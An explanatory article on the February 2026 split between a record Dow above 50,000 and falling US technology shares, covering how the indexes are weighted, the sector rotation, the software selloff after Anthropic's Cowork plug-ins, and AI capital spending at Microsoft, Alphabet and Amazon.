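# The February 2026 split between a record Dow and falling technology shares

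## Stock indexes, sector rotation and the K-shaped market

On Friday, February 6, 2026, the Dow Jones Industrial Average (the Dow), an index of 30 large US companies, closed above 50,000 for the first time. In the same week, according to E*TRADE (2026), Amazon shares fell 12%, their worst week in a decade, and the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, slipped into a loss for the year. The Dow could reach a record while technology shares fell because most of the largest technology companies have little weight in the Dow and many other shares were rising.

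Investors worried that new AI tools would replace existing software and that the biggest technology companies would never earn back what they were spending on AI. Franzese (2026), in *AI Boom Underpinning a K-Shaped Economy?*, put the loss among the largest technology companies at more than $1 trillion. Many analysts saw the month as a rotation, in which investors move from one group of shares to another, while others feared a bubble or the start of a crisis. The headline indexes alone cannot show which interpretation is right, because each summarizes the same share prices differently.

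### How the indexes weight their members

The Dow is a price-weighted index. As Bakasa (2026), in *130 Years of Stewardship*, recounts, Charles Dow started it in 1896 by adding up the share prices of 12 industrial companies and dividing by 12, which gave 40.94. The method has survived, with 30 companies and a different divisor:

Dow = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₃₀) / d

Here each p is the price of one share and d is the divisor. The operator, S&P Dow Jones Indices, changes the divisor whenever a member company splits its shares or a new one joins, so that these events alone do not move the index. After 130 years of such adjustments, the divisor is well below one, which is why the index is far larger than the sum of the prices.

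For February 2026 the divisor follows from a figure in MarketWatch's *Goldman Sachs, 3M Share Losses Lead Dow's 150-Point Drop* (2026): on February 13, a $1 move in any member moved the Dow by 6.16 points. The divisor was therefore 1/6.16, or about 0.162, and at 50,000 points the 30 prices added up to roughly $8,100. That day Goldman Sachs shares were down $22.31 and 3M shares $2.70. Together that is $25.01, and multiplying by 6.16 gives a drag of 154 points, of which Goldman accounted for 137. (The divisor changed again on June 29, 2026, when Alphabet joined the index, as S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Alphabet Set to Join and Honeywell International to Remain in Dow Jones* (2026) had announced. The later value, about 0.168, gives wrong answers for February.)

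A company's weight in the Dow is its share price divided by the sum of all 30 share prices. The number of shares is not part of the calculation, so a company's total market value does not determine its weight.

The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, uses market value instead. The formula multiplies each price by the number of shares q that trade freely, adds up the results and divides by a divisor of its own:

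S&P 500 = (p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … ) / d

S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Index Mathematics Methodology* compares an index weighted by market value to a portfolio of all the available shares of every member, with the total value scaled down to a manageable number. The Nasdaq Composite and the Nasdaq 100 are also weighted by market value, but the Nasdaq 100 limits the weights of its largest members. The Composite covers nearly all the shares on the Nasdaq exchange, while the Nasdaq 100 covers 100 of the largest companies outside finance. Technology made up about 67% of the Nasdaq 100 in June 2026, according to CME Group, which runs futures exchanges.

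The equal-weighted S&P 500 contains the same companies as the S&P 500 but gives each a weight of about 0.2%, which S&P resets every quarter. Just after a reset, its return is the simple average of its members' returns. It shows how the typical large company's shares did, even when the largest companies' shares did much better or worse.

Three invented companies are enough to make the methods disagree.

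| | Harbor Bank | Quill Software | Mill Foods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price before | $800 | $100 | $100 |
| Price after | $840 | $90 | $108 |
| Change | +5% | −10% | +8% |
| Number of shares | 100 million | 4 billion | 200 million |
| Market value before | $80 billion | $400 billion | $20 billion |
| Market value after | $84 billion | $360 billion | $21.6 billion |

The sum of the prices rises from $1,000 to $1,038, so a price-weighted index rises 3.8%. With a divisor of 0.02, it would go from 50,000 to 51,900. Total market value drops from $500 billion to $465.6 billion, so an index weighted by market value falls 6.9%. The equal-weighted return is a gain of 1%, the average of the three percentage changes.

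If Harbor Bank had split its shares eight for one beforehand, it would have had 800 million shares at $100 each. The business would be the same, and so would the market-value and equal-weighted returns. But the price-weighted gain would fall from 3.8% to 1%, because the bank's 5% rise would add $5 to the sum of share prices instead of $40. A price-weighted return therefore depends partly on how many shares each company has divided its stock into.

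Goldman Sachs had a much larger weight in the Dow than Apple in February 2026 because the index weights companies by share price. Goldman's shares traded near $930 at the time of the record, compared with $275 for Apple, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Top Dow Contributors Over the Past 10,000 Points* (2026). The table below compares Dow weights for February 17, from IndexArb's *Index Component Weights of Stocks in the Dow Jones Industrial Average* (2026), with S&P 500 weights for March 19, from US500's *S&P 500 Companies By Sector* (2026). The dates are a month apart, but the differences between the two indexes are far too large for that to matter.

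| Company | Weight in the Dow | Weight in the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 11.39% | 0.41% |
| Caterpillar | 9.51% | 0.54% |
| Microsoft | 4.93% | 4.81% |
| Apple | 3.28% | 6.18% |
| Amazon | 2.50% | 3.74% |
| Nvidia | 2.30% | 7.12% |
| Salesforce | 2.29% | 0.31% |

Nvidia, the chip designer at the center of the AI boom, counts for about 17 times as much as Goldman Sachs in the S&P 500 because its market value is so much larger. In the Dow, Goldman counts for about five times as much as Nvidia because Nvidia's shares cost only around $185. A 10% fall in Nvidia would take about 0.7% off the S&P 500 and 0.2% off the Dow. The same fall in Goldman would take 1.1% off the Dow and barely move the S&P 500. Investors who held the Dow through a fund had the same tilt toward Goldman, which made up 11.97% of one exchange-traded fund that tracks the index, according to *Dow Jones Sets Record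 and Breaks Past 50,000* (South, 2026).

The Dow's membership adds to the effect, because the index did not include Alphabet, Meta or Tesla in February. The Magnificent Seven (those three plus Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia) made up about 33% of the S&P 500 on the March figures, and the four in the Dow made up 13% of that index.

The Dow does include software companies, though. Microsoft and Salesforce together had a weight of 7.2% in the Dow and 5.1% in the S&P 500, so falls in those two shares hurt the Dow more. But the Dow did not have a heavy weight in the other technology giants, and held banks and machinery companies in their place. Preston (2026) compares the two indexes by sector in *The Dow* and reports that, at the end of January, price weighting tilted the Dow toward financial and industrial companies and away from information technology and communications. South reports that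 by the day of the record, the Dow fund was up 4.25% for the year and a fund tracking the S&P 500 was up 1.28%.

Stocks outside technology really were strong, and the Dow's price weighting magnified that strength. UBS (2026) found the equal-weighted S&P 500 near its highs in mid-February, when the software companies in the S&P 500 had lost about 17% since the start of the year. Goldman's share price has no special influence on an equal-weighted index, so price weighting can't explain why that index did well.

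### Rotation, correction, bear market and crisis

In a rotation, some investors cut their holdings of one group of shares and buy another, while staying invested in shares. Investors as a whole cannot sell out of technology, because every sale has a buyer. Only the price and the owners of the shares change.

Sector prices can diverge without investors moving money from one sector to another. If news persuades everyone that software companies will earn less, their shares can drop on very little trading, and bank shares can rise the same afternoon for unrelated reasons. Diverging prices are therefore consistent with a rotation but do not establish one. Records of fund flows and of who traded what are better evidence.

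Index returns are a rougher check. According to CME Group, if the heaviest sector of the S&P 500 falls and pulls the index down while the equal-weighted version rises or holds steady, investors may be rotating into other sectors. If both versions fall together, the selling is general. Some divergence is ordinary, because the two versions move together less closely than they used to. CME Group calculates that the correlation between their daily returns (1 would mean perfect lockstep) used to be around 0.95 but has often been near 0.8 since 2020, as a few technology companies grew to dominate the S&P 500.

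The terms "correction" and "bear market" describe only the size of a fall. By convention, a correction is a drop of at least 10% from a recent high and a bear market is a drop of at least 20%, though these thresholds have no theoretical basis. Both terms can apply to an index, a sector or a single share, so software shares can be in a bear market while the Dow sets records. A rotation may well include a bear market in the shares investors are leaving.

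A financial crisis is a breakdown of lending in which banks or other lenders take losses, or lose their own funding, and stop extending credit. Previously sound borrowers then have to cut spending or sell assets at whatever price they can get, which causes further losses. Lender failures and credit spreads (the extra yield that borrowers pay over US government debt) show a crisis more clearly than share prices do.

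Share prices can fall sharply with or without a financial crisis, so a trillion-dollar loss in technology shares does not by itself show whether there is one. On October 19, 1987, the Dow lost 22.6% in one day, yet banks kept lending and the index finished the year 2.3% above where it had started. In 2008 it lost 34% over the year as major lenders failed and credit became scarce, and a deep recession followed.

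### Cyclical, defensive, growth and value shares

The shares investors buy in a rotation give some indication of what they expect. Cyclical shares belong to companies whose profits swing with the economy, such as banks, airlines and machinery makers. Defensive shares belong to companies that sell things people keep buying in a recession, such as food, household products, medicines and electricity. A move from technology into cyclical shares suggests confidence in economic growth, while a move into defensive shares suggests caution.

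Commentators do not always use these terms this way. South, for example, calls Caterpillar defensive, although demand for its construction and mining equipment rises and falls with investment, and most analysts would call it a clear example of a cyclical stock. Labeling Caterpillar defensive would make the Dow's record look like a flight to safety.

Growth shares are expensive relative to a company's current profits because investors expect those profits to rise quickly, while value shares are cheap relative to profits, assets or dividends. Someone who pays 40 times a company's annual profit is paying mostly for earnings many years ahead, so a new doubt about the distant future, such as whether customers will still need a software product in 2035, can sharply lower the price even if this year's results are excellent. The two pairs of terms overlap, so a bank can be both cyclical and value.

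By March 2026, technology shares worldwide had come to trade at a discount to industrial shares, according to Rothschild & Co's *The ‘K shaped’ stock market* (2026).

### The two meanings of "K-shaped"

In the spring of 2020, economists used letters to describe how the economy might recover from the pandemic, with V for a quick rebound, U for a slow one and L for none. Rogelberg, Roytburg and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Economists agree*, trace the K to an anonymous Twitter user, Ivan the K, who asked why nobody was talking about a "K recovery" in which some things would bounce back and others would not. That September, Ritholtz (2020) could find no reference earlier than April. Peter Atwater, who teaches economics at William & Mary, made the phrase popular. According to Fortune (2025), he credits Ivan the K with coining it and says he himself was the first to adopt it.

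Ivan's question left unclear what would recover, while Atwater's version was about people. According to William & Mary (2025), he had noticed that those who could work from home soon felt much better, while hospital workers, supermarket clerks and factory workers felt worse and worse. The phrase later came to cover wealth and spending as well. Rogelberg and colleagues cite an estimate by Mark Zandi, chief economist of Moody's Analytics, that the wealthiest 10% of Americans accounted for 49% of consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025.

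Writers on the stock market adopted the term "K-shaped" almost at once. In August 2020 the S&P 500 reached a record while most of its members were still below their earlier prices, and the Financial Times' *‘K-shaped’ stock recovery widens gap between winners and losers* (2020) placed Apple and Amazon among the winners. By early 2026 Rothschild & Co was using the term for a different split, in which chipmakers and builders of AI infrastructure rose while software companies fell. Its version also included a middle group of older industries that AI seemed unlikely to harm.

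A K-shaped economy is a claim about households, based on incomes, spending and confidence surveys, while a K-shaped market is a claim about the returns on different shares. Either can be true without the other. Both claims circulated in February 2026, sometimes in the same article. Franzese, for example, put technology on the rising arm of a K-shaped economy and, a few paragraphs later, described the sharp falls in Microsoft and Amazon.

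The confusion matters because one split can widen while the other narrows. Rich households own most shares. Lisa Shalett of Morgan Stanley Wealth Management, whom Rogelberg and colleagues quote, calculated that the top 40% of households by income control nearly 85% of American wealth, two-thirds of which is tied directly to the stock market. So the people who lost most when software shares fell were mostly on the upper arm of the household K. When share prices fell in 2022, the confidence of the richest and poorest thirds of Americans moved closer together in the University of Michigan's consumer survey.

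## October 2025 to January 2026: investors turn from large US technology shares

The Dow passed 50,000 in February 2026 as technology shares fell, repeating a pattern from the previous autumn. On November 12, 2025, the Dow closed above 48,000 for the first time while the Nasdaq Composite fell 0.3%. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2025) attributed the difference to a rotation from the largest technology companies into value shares. According to *Nasdaq sets record highs as investors return to tech stocks* (Agarwal, 2026), the AI company Anthropic introduced the tools that alarmed investors in software companies only in early February. Those tools therefore cannot have started the rotation.

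### The peak in October 2025

Edwards and Didio's *In the Shadows of Giants* calculates that the ten largest companies made up almost 40% of the S&P 500 by mid-2025, a share last reached in the mid-1960s. The top five made up about 27% at the end of August. Schwab Asset Management's *Every Brea(d)th You Take* puts both figures well above their peaks in 2000, when the dot-com bust was starting. By October 31, the top 20 made up 50.8% of the index, up from 28% ten years earlier, according to SIFMA's *Equities and Options Monthly Metrics October* (2025).

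AI-related companies accounted for most of the rise. For *Smothering Heights*, J.P. Morgan Asset Management identified 42 of them in the S&P 500, including some electric utilities and equipment makers, and measured their growth from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to December 2025. Their share prices rose 190%, while the rest of the index rose 26%. The 42 companies produced 78% of the index's price gain and 66% of its earnings growth. Their earnings rose 153%, so profits supported most of the market's concentration in these companies, but investors were also paying about 15% more for each dollar of those profits than three years before.

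The Nasdaq Composite peaked on October 29, 2025, the day Nvidia's market value first passed $5 trillion. The index closed at 23,958.47, according to investingLive's *Nasdaq index closes at a new record high* (2025), and did not close higher until April 15, 2026. The technology sector's weight in the S&P 500 also reached a record on October 29, at about 36%, as Msika reported in *Tech is getting left behind in S&P 500's latest rebound*. That figure understates how concentrated the S&P 500 was in large technology companies, because the official sector leaves out Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Tesla.

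Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta published their quarterly results that evening. Microsoft beat forecasts for revenue and profit, but its shares fell 4.4% in late trading, while Alphabet's rose 4.7%. Meta raised its forecast for 2025 capital spending to $72 billion and said it would spend notably more in 2026. Its shares fell sharply, and by early December they were 14% below their October 28 level.

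The Magnificent Seven had stopped moving as a group well before February 2026. Capital Group's *Fresh breadth?* found that other companies supplied 59% of the S&P 500's return in the first nine months of 2025, after three years in which the seven had supplied most of it. The seven still gained 25% in 2025 as a whole, against 16% for the S&P 500, but *Magnificent 7's stock market dominance shows signs of cracking* (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026) credits that entirely to Alphabet and Nvidia. Most of the seven did worse than the index, for the first time since 2022.

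### Sectors, styles and countries

By December 3 the S&P 500 was almost back at its October record, although its technology sector was still down 4.2%. The index's ten best performers since the peak included the drug companies Eli Lilly and Biogen. On December 11 the S&P 500 and the Dow both set records while the Nasdaq Composite fell, after Oracle surprised analysts with plans to spend more on AI, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday, 12/11/2025* (2025).

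*Markets recalibrate amid shifting currents* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, compares S&P 500 sector returns before the turn (May 2 to October 31, 2025) and after it (November 3, 2025, to March 5, 2026). In the later period, banks, energy, industrial companies, consumer staples and materials led, and all beat information technology. Each company counts equally in its sector's average, so the typical technology company lagged, not just the largest ones.

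The later period is too long to show when the shift happened, however, because it includes February's fall in software shares and the first days of a war in the Middle East, which pushed up oil prices. Evidence from January alone also points to a shift. Energy, materials and industrial shares led that month and technology lagged, according to Endowus' *The emerging markets story continues* (2026).

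Among large US companies, value shares outperformed growth shares in the fourth quarter of 2025, returning 3.8% compared with 1.1%, although growth was still ahead for the full year, according to FTSE Russell's *US Russell Quarterly Spotlight Q4 2025*. The gap widened to six percentage points in January, according to ClearBridge's *New Year, Same Rotation*.

Small companies took longer to pull ahead. In the table below, the fourth-quarter figures come from FTSE Russell for US shares and from Simply Wall St's *Why international stocks are starting to outpace the US* for the rest. The January figures come from S&P Global Market Intelligence's *S&P 500 rises 1.4% in January; small-cap stocks outperform* (2026), The Capital Spectator's *Major Asset Classes* (2026) and Endowus. The sources use different indexes, so small gaps between the figures mean little.

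| | Fourth quarter of 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large US companies | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Small US companies | 2.2% | 5.3% |
| Developed markets outside the US | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Emerging markets | 4.7% | 8.3% |

In the fourth quarter, the 200 or so largest US companies returned 3.0% and medium-sized ones only 0.2%. FTSE Russell's *Equity Factor Insights Q4 2025* (2026) describes investors seeking safety in value shares and larger companies. This and the strength of drug companies suggest that investors were cautious in the first stage of the rotation. In January they turned to small companies, which usually suffer most in a recession.

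Investors began moving into foreign shares before October. Shares outside the US gained more than 28% in 2025, compared with nearly 16% for US shares, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. Murugaboopathy reports that analysts gave several reasons for the move, including a weaker dollar, which raises the value of foreign shares to an American owner, and a wider choice of cyclical companies. Foreign shares were also cheaper. At the end of January, investors paid about 22 times expected annual earnings for US shares, 15 times for European shares and 14 times for emerging-market shares.

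Some of the money that went abroad stayed in AI. South Korean shares rose 23% in January, and the country's two largest companies, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, make memory chips for AI data centers. FTSE Russell's *Monthly Performance Report US February 2026* (2026) links the strength of Asian markets that month to a surge in hardware shares. The Capital Spectator's emerging-markets fund, which holds no Korean shares, gained 5.0%, well below the 8.3% in the table.

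### The Russell 2000's 14-day run

The Russell 2000, an index of about 2,000 smaller US companies, beat the S&P 500 on each of the first 14 trading days of 2026, from January 2 to January 22. Schaeffer's *Will the Russell 2000 Continue to Outperform the S&P 500?* (2026) found only one longer run since 1988, which lasted 16 days and ended in May 1996. When the 2026 run reached nine days, Dranishnikova (2026), citing Bloomberg, wrote that it matched the longest since 1990, but the 1996 run was longer.

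The Russell's run of outperforming the S&P 500 did not extend to the Nasdaq Composite. On January 7 the Nasdaq rose 0.2% and the Russell fell 0.3%, according to the Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday, 1/7/2026* (2026). The Nasdaq also outperformed on January 22, rising 0.9% while the Russell rose 0.8%, according to the agency's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday, 1/22/2026* (2026). Only nine trading days lie between those dates, so the Russell could not have outperformed the Nasdaq ten days in a row in that period. Its margin over the S&P 500 was also narrow on January 7, when the Russell lost 0.29% and the S&P 500 lost 0.34%.

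By January 22 the Russell was up 9.5% for the year and the S&P 500 about 1%. The Russell then lost nearly half of that gain in the last six trading days of the month. Larger companies outside technology did well too. By January 15 the equal-weighted S&P 500 had risen 4.2% and the standard version 1.5%, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* for that day.

Schaeffer's found that after earlier runs of at least eight days, the Russell beat the S&P 500 74% of the time over the following month, but slightly less than half the time over six months. In 2026 the Russell kept its lead, finishing the first half of the year more than 12 percentage points ahead, its best relative performance since 2001 (Adinolfi and Wang, *Small-cap stocks just had their best start to a year since 1991*, 2026).

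### Earnings, growth and lower interest rates

Many analysts explained the rotation by profit growth, without citing fear of AI. They said investors had paid extra for large technology companies because few others were increasing their profits quickly, and now the others were catching up. Wittenstein and Vlastelica report early January forecasts that profits would rise in 2026 by about 18% at the Magnificent Seven, the slowest pace since 2022, and by 13% at the other companies in the S&P 500. David Lefkowitz of UBS Global Wealth Management told them that earnings growth was already spreading to more companies. Scott Chronert of Citi and Jeff Schulze of ClearBridge, who had long predicted that more companies would share in the market's gains, also based their case on profits.

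Results already published gave them some support. In the third quarter of 2025, the Magnificent Seven contributed 4.1 percentage points to the S&P 500's earnings growth and the index's other companies contributed 9.4, according to BNY's *Are earnings broadening beyond the magnificent 7?*. The seven supplied about 30% of the growth, a little less than their share of the index's market value. But the other companies include Broadcom, Micron and other chipmakers that were growing because of AI, so some of the growth outside the seven also came from AI.

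The economy looked strong as well. In December the Federal Reserve raised its forecast for growth in 2026 from 1.8% to 2.3%, and Goldman Sachs expected 2.6%, according to TradeStation's *Tech Splits*. By mid-January the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's model, which makes unofficial running estimates from incomplete data, put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of 5.3%, according to Benzinga's *Small Caps Emerge As 2026's Early Winners* (2026). ClearBridge expected tax refunds under the 2025 tax law to lift spending in the first half of 2026. In February UBS still predicted that government stimulus and lower interest rates would broaden the rally by helping more sectors.

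Lower rates matter most to small companies, which have more debt at floating rates. The Federal Reserve cut its main rate three times in 2025, by 0.75 percentage points in all. If the cuts pass through in full, a company with $200 million of floating-rate debt saves $1.5 million a year, equal to 15% of a $10 million annual profit. An inflation report on January 13 strengthened investors' hopes of at least two more cuts in 2026, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday, 1/13/2026* (2026).

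Braganti and Heimann (2026) give nearly the opposite explanation in *What's Hot*, that interest rates were too high. High rates reduce what investors will pay for profits far in the future, which hurts growth shares. Both accounts can be true, since floating-rate loans follow short-term rates and share valuations depend more on long-term ones. But the BIS found that long-term US yields hardly changed over the period, which makes them a poor explanation for a shift that began in November. Braganti and Heimann's other explanation, that investors took profits on shares too many of them already owned, fits the timing better.

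On January 15 the two-year Treasury yield, which tracks expectations for the Federal Reserve's rate, closed at its highest since early December, and officials were signaling that the next cut might be months away. Cyclical shares kept rising anyway. Briefing.com attributed their gains to hopes for a strong economy, which seems a better explanation for January than expected rate cuts.

### How the growth explanation differs from the AI explanation

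Large technology shares should lag under either explanation. If growth was the cause, small technology companies should also have risen along with other small companies. They did, according to Bespoke Investment Group strategists cited by Dranishnikova. From November 20 to mid-January, the average technology share in the Russell 2000 far outperformed the large technology companies. This is evidence against the view that investors were leaving technology in general. It is weaker evidence against fears about AI in particular, because some small technology companies supply the data centers and because Bespoke compared a simple average with an index dominated by the largest companies.

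If the growth explanation is right, cyclical shares should also have beaten defensive ones. They mostly did in January, but the strength of drug companies in November and the presence of consumer staples among the BIS's leading sectors fit that explanation less well.

Lori Calvasina's team at RBC Capital Markets set a stricter test in early December, writing that the rotation would not last long unless earnings growth shifted from technology companies, whose profits were still rising quickly, toward other sectors. That shift did not happen in the following months. At the start of the year, analysts expected technology companies' first-quarter profits to grow 35.8%. By April 10 they expected 46.2%, more than for any other sector, and the Nasdaq Composite set a new record on April 15. S&P 500 earnings grew about 28% in the first quarter, twice the forecast at the start of April, and AI companies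 were responsible for much of the optimism, according to The Standard's *Nasdaq hits record as AI chip stocks surge*. In July the ten largest companies still made up roughly 38% of the S&P 500 (Chase, 2026). The forecast of broader earnings growth was right about small companies' shares, but technology kept its lead in profits.

Faster economic growth also doesn't obviously explain why investors were already selling software companies and buying chipmakers at the turn of the year. In the week to January 2, semiconductor shares rose more than 2% while the technology sector as a whole fell 1.5%. The memory-chip makers Micron and SanDisk gained 11% and 10%, and the software company Palantir lost 11%. TradeStation saw a move from expensive shares to cheap ones, which fits the fall in Palantir, priced at 115 times its annual revenue, but not the moves in Nvidia and Microsoft. Nvidia, at 24 times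 revenue, fell only 0.9%, while Microsoft, at half that multiple, lost 3%.

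## 28 January to 5 February 2026: software shares and the big AI spenders fall

On Friday, January 30, 2026, Anthropic released 11 plug-ins, including one for legal work, for Cowork, a product built around its AI model Claude. The following Tuesday, February 3, investors sold shares in legal publishers, data companies and most of the US software industry. Many traders blamed the release, though software shares were already falling. IGV, an exchange-traded fund that tracks them, lost 15% in January, its worst month since 2008, according to *Anthropic AI tool sparks selloff from software to broader market*. February 3 was the fund's sixth losing day in a row, so the streak began on January 27, before Anthropic released the plug-ins and before Microsoft reported record spending on AI.

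### The plug-ins and per-seat pricing

Cowork is an AI agent that takes a goal from a user, works through the steps and produces a finished piece of work. A plug-in adapts it to one kind of job. Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins* describes each plug-in as a set of files containing instructions, commands and connections to outside data. It covers the legal plug-in in a single line, listing document review, risk flagging and compliance tracking. Anthropic offered the plug-ins to paying users as a "research preview" and had not yet built proper tools for sharing them across a company. Its website told users to have a licensed attorney check the output.

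Legal AI startups had already attracted investors. Easton and colleagues note that Harvey was valued at $5 billion the previous June and its rival Legora at $1.8 billion in October. Those companies build their products on models from developers such as Anthropic, which was now offering its own legal product. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) notes that customers might now save money by going directly to the maker of the model. For Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw legal database, the threat was less to the database than to its software for automating legal work, according to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*.

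Investors also sold Salesforce, whose main product helps sales teams keep track of customers, because of a larger worry about how software companies charge. Many sell subscriptions priced per seat, meaning per employee who uses the product. Suppose a customer pays $100 a month for each of 1,000 service staff, or $1.2 million a year. If AI agents let 600 people do the same work, the customer cancels 400 seats and its annual bill drops to $720,000, even if it likes the software just as much. The software company saves very little by serving fewer users, so most of the lost $480,000 comes out of its profit.

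An agent could also make the software itself unnecessary. Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar, executives at the software company Palantir, argued on an earnings call that AI had become good enough at writing and managing business software to make many subscription products irrelevant, as Fortune (2026) reported. A software company can respond by charging for its own agents, or for completed tasks instead of seats, but it then has to compete with the companies whose models do the work.

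The latest results showed little sign of lost seats. Microsoft (2026) reported that business customers paid for more than 450 million seats of Microsoft 365, its office software, 6% more than a year earlier. Revenue from those subscriptions grew 17%, so Microsoft was also earning more per seat.

Investors took the plug-ins seriously because Anthropic's coding tools had transformed software development over the previous year, as Ford and Reinicke (2026) point out in *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI’s path*. That made it easier to believe that other office work would follow. Jackson Ader, an analyst at KeyBanc, wrote that sales, marketing or finance might be next after law. Anthropic's 11 plug-ins already included one for each of these fields.

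### Three days of selling

The selling on February 3 started in London, where Experian, RELX and the London Stock Exchange Group fell steeply before US markets opened. Thomson Reuters was down nearly 18% at one point, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026), and had its worst day on record. Goodman, in *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*, puts Thomson Reuters' loss at about 15%, with RELX down 14%, the Dutch publisher Wolters Kluwer 13% and LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, nearly 20%. Investors then sold shares across most of the software industry and in investment firms that had lent to it. IGV lost 4.6%, and a Goldman Sachs basket of US software shares lost 6%, its largest one-day fall since April 2025.

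Fortune attributed the day's losses to Karp and Sankar's argument, while most other reports attributed them to Anthropic. Anthropic seems the more likely cause because legal publishers and data companies fell first, which an argument about business software in general would not explain. Palantir's executives may still have helped spread the worry to companies such as Salesforce.

The S&P 500 fell 0.8% that Tuesday and the Nasdaq 100 fell 1.6%, but most shares in the S&P 500 rose, as did the Russell 2000 (Nazareth, 2026, *Stock rotation hits tech giants as small caps rise*).

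On Wednesday, February 4, chipmakers fell more than software companies. Nazareth (2026), in *Tech giants tumble anew in momentum-trade unwind*, reports that an index of chipmakers lost 4.4% and the software fund IGV lost 1.8%, while the equal-weighted S&P 500 gained 0.9%. AMD, which competes with Nvidia, lost 17% after publishing a disappointing forecast. Investors were also selling many kinds of shares that had recently risen, and a fund that chooses shares for their recent gains lost 3.7%. Fear that AI would replace software cannot explain the fall in chipmakers, since AI that did more office work would need more chips.

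Software led the losses again on Thursday. The S&P 500's software and services index fell 4.6%, with ServiceNow down 7.6%, Microsoft 5% and Salesforce 4.7%, according to Singh and Ahmed. Thomson Reuters lost another 5.6%, although it raised its dividend and its results roughly matched forecasts. In Europe, the London Stock Exchange Group gained 5.8%, RELX 2.9% and Wolters Kluwer 2%. Investors were buying back some of the companies that the legal plug-in threatened most directly while still selling American software companies with no legal business.

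### Capital spending at Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon

The large technology companies fell for a different reason. Between January 28 and February 5, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon reported strong growth alongside very large capital spending, most of it on data centers and chips for AI.

Microsoft reported first, on the evening of January 28. According to GeekWire, its quarterly revenue was $81.3 billion, above the $80.3 billion analysts expected, and its adjusted earnings were $4.14 a share, above the expected $3.85. Capital spending rose 66% from a year earlier to $37.5 billion. Revenue at Azure, which rents out computing power, grew 39%, just short of the average forecast of 39.4% cited in Tech Newsday's *Microsoft suffers sharpest one-day stock fall since 2020* (2026).

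The next day Microsoft shares fell 10% and the company lost $357 billion in market value. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s $357 Billion Rout Is Worst Since Deepseek Hit Nvidia* (2026) ranks this as the second-largest one-day loss in stock market history, after the $593 billion Nvidia lost in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable AI model.

A shortfall of 0.4 percentage points at Azure seems too small to cause such a loss by itself. On Microsoft's earnings call, Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley suggested that investors doubted the return on capital spending because it was growing faster than they had expected and Azure perhaps a little more slowly. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, replied that the company was short of chips and had given many of the new ones to its own products and researchers. If all the AI chips installed in the previous two quarters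 had gone to Azure, she said, its growth would have been above 40%. Microsoft's shares dropped even though she also forecast that capital spending would fall in the following quarter.

Mark Moerdler of Bernstein raised the concern that Microsoft spreads the cost of its servers over six years, while its contracts with business customers run for two and a half years on average. Hood answered that shorter office-software contracts lower the average and that customers had already contracted to use many of the AI chips for most of the chips' useful life. Those commitments make idle chips less likely, but Microsoft still depends on those customers being able to pay. OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion in contracted business.

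Alphabet reported on February 4 and forecast capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026. It had spent $91.4 billion in 2025 and $52.5 billion in 2024, according to Fortune (2026). Analysts had expected only $115 billion to $120 billion for 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Alphabet’s 2026 capex forecast soars* (2026). But Google Search revenue grew 17%, and Alphabet's annual revenue passed $400 billion for the first time, according to its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*. Alphabet's shares fell only 0.55% the next day, according to The Standard's *Wall Street ends sharply down as AI worries weigh* (2026).

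Amazon reported fourth-quarter results on February 5, after its shares had fallen 4.4% during the day. The company planned to invest about $200 billion in 2026, compared with the $131.8 billion it spent on property and equipment in 2025 (Amazon, 2026). Analysts had expected $160 billion, according to CRN's *Amazon Q4 Earnings*. The shares fell another 10% in late trading. Amazon's cloud business had grown 24%, its fastest rate in 13 quarters, and chief executive Andy Jassy told analysts he expected strong returns on the investment.

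Amazon's cash flow shows why investors were uneasy. Its operations generated $139.5 billion in cash in 2025. After spending on property and equipment, net of proceeds from sales and incentives, it had $11.2 billion left, down from $38.2 billion in 2024. To cover $200 billion of investment without borrowing or using its savings, Amazon would need its operating cash flow to rise 43% in one year.

Investors seem to have tolerated high spending when they could see revenue growing with it. The size of the spending increase does not explain the share prices by itself. Alphabet's planned spending exceeded analysts' forecasts by about 50% and its shares barely moved, while Amazon's exceeded them by 25% and its shares fell 10%. Meta also planned to spend more than expected, but its shares initially rose. *A stock market doom loop is hitting everything that touches AI* (Wittenstein and Vlastelica,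 2026) attributes that rise to Meta's strong revenue growth.

Investors were becoming less tolerant of heavy spending by mid-February, when even Alphabet was 11% below its recent peak. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together were expected to spend more than $600 billion in 2026. On February 10, UBS cut its rating on technology shares and estimated that capital spending would take almost all of the largest data-center builders' operating cash flow, up from an average of 40% over the previous ten years. These companies were also borrowing more to pay for it.

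### Can both fears be true?

Investors sold Salesforce because they feared AI would work well enough to replace its products, and sold Amazon because they feared AI would not earn back what the company was spending on it. Julia Wang of Nomura, whom Wittenstein and Vlastelica quote, said that both things could not be true.

Wang is right if the spending fails because few people want AI. Tom Essaye of The Sevens Report, a market newsletter, compared the data-center builders to the industrialists who paid to wire the United States for electricity, and asked what would have happened if people had preferred candles. The industrialists would have lost a fortune, but the candle makers would have been fine. Similarly, if businesses have little use for AI agents, Amazon wastes its money but Salesforce keeps its customers.

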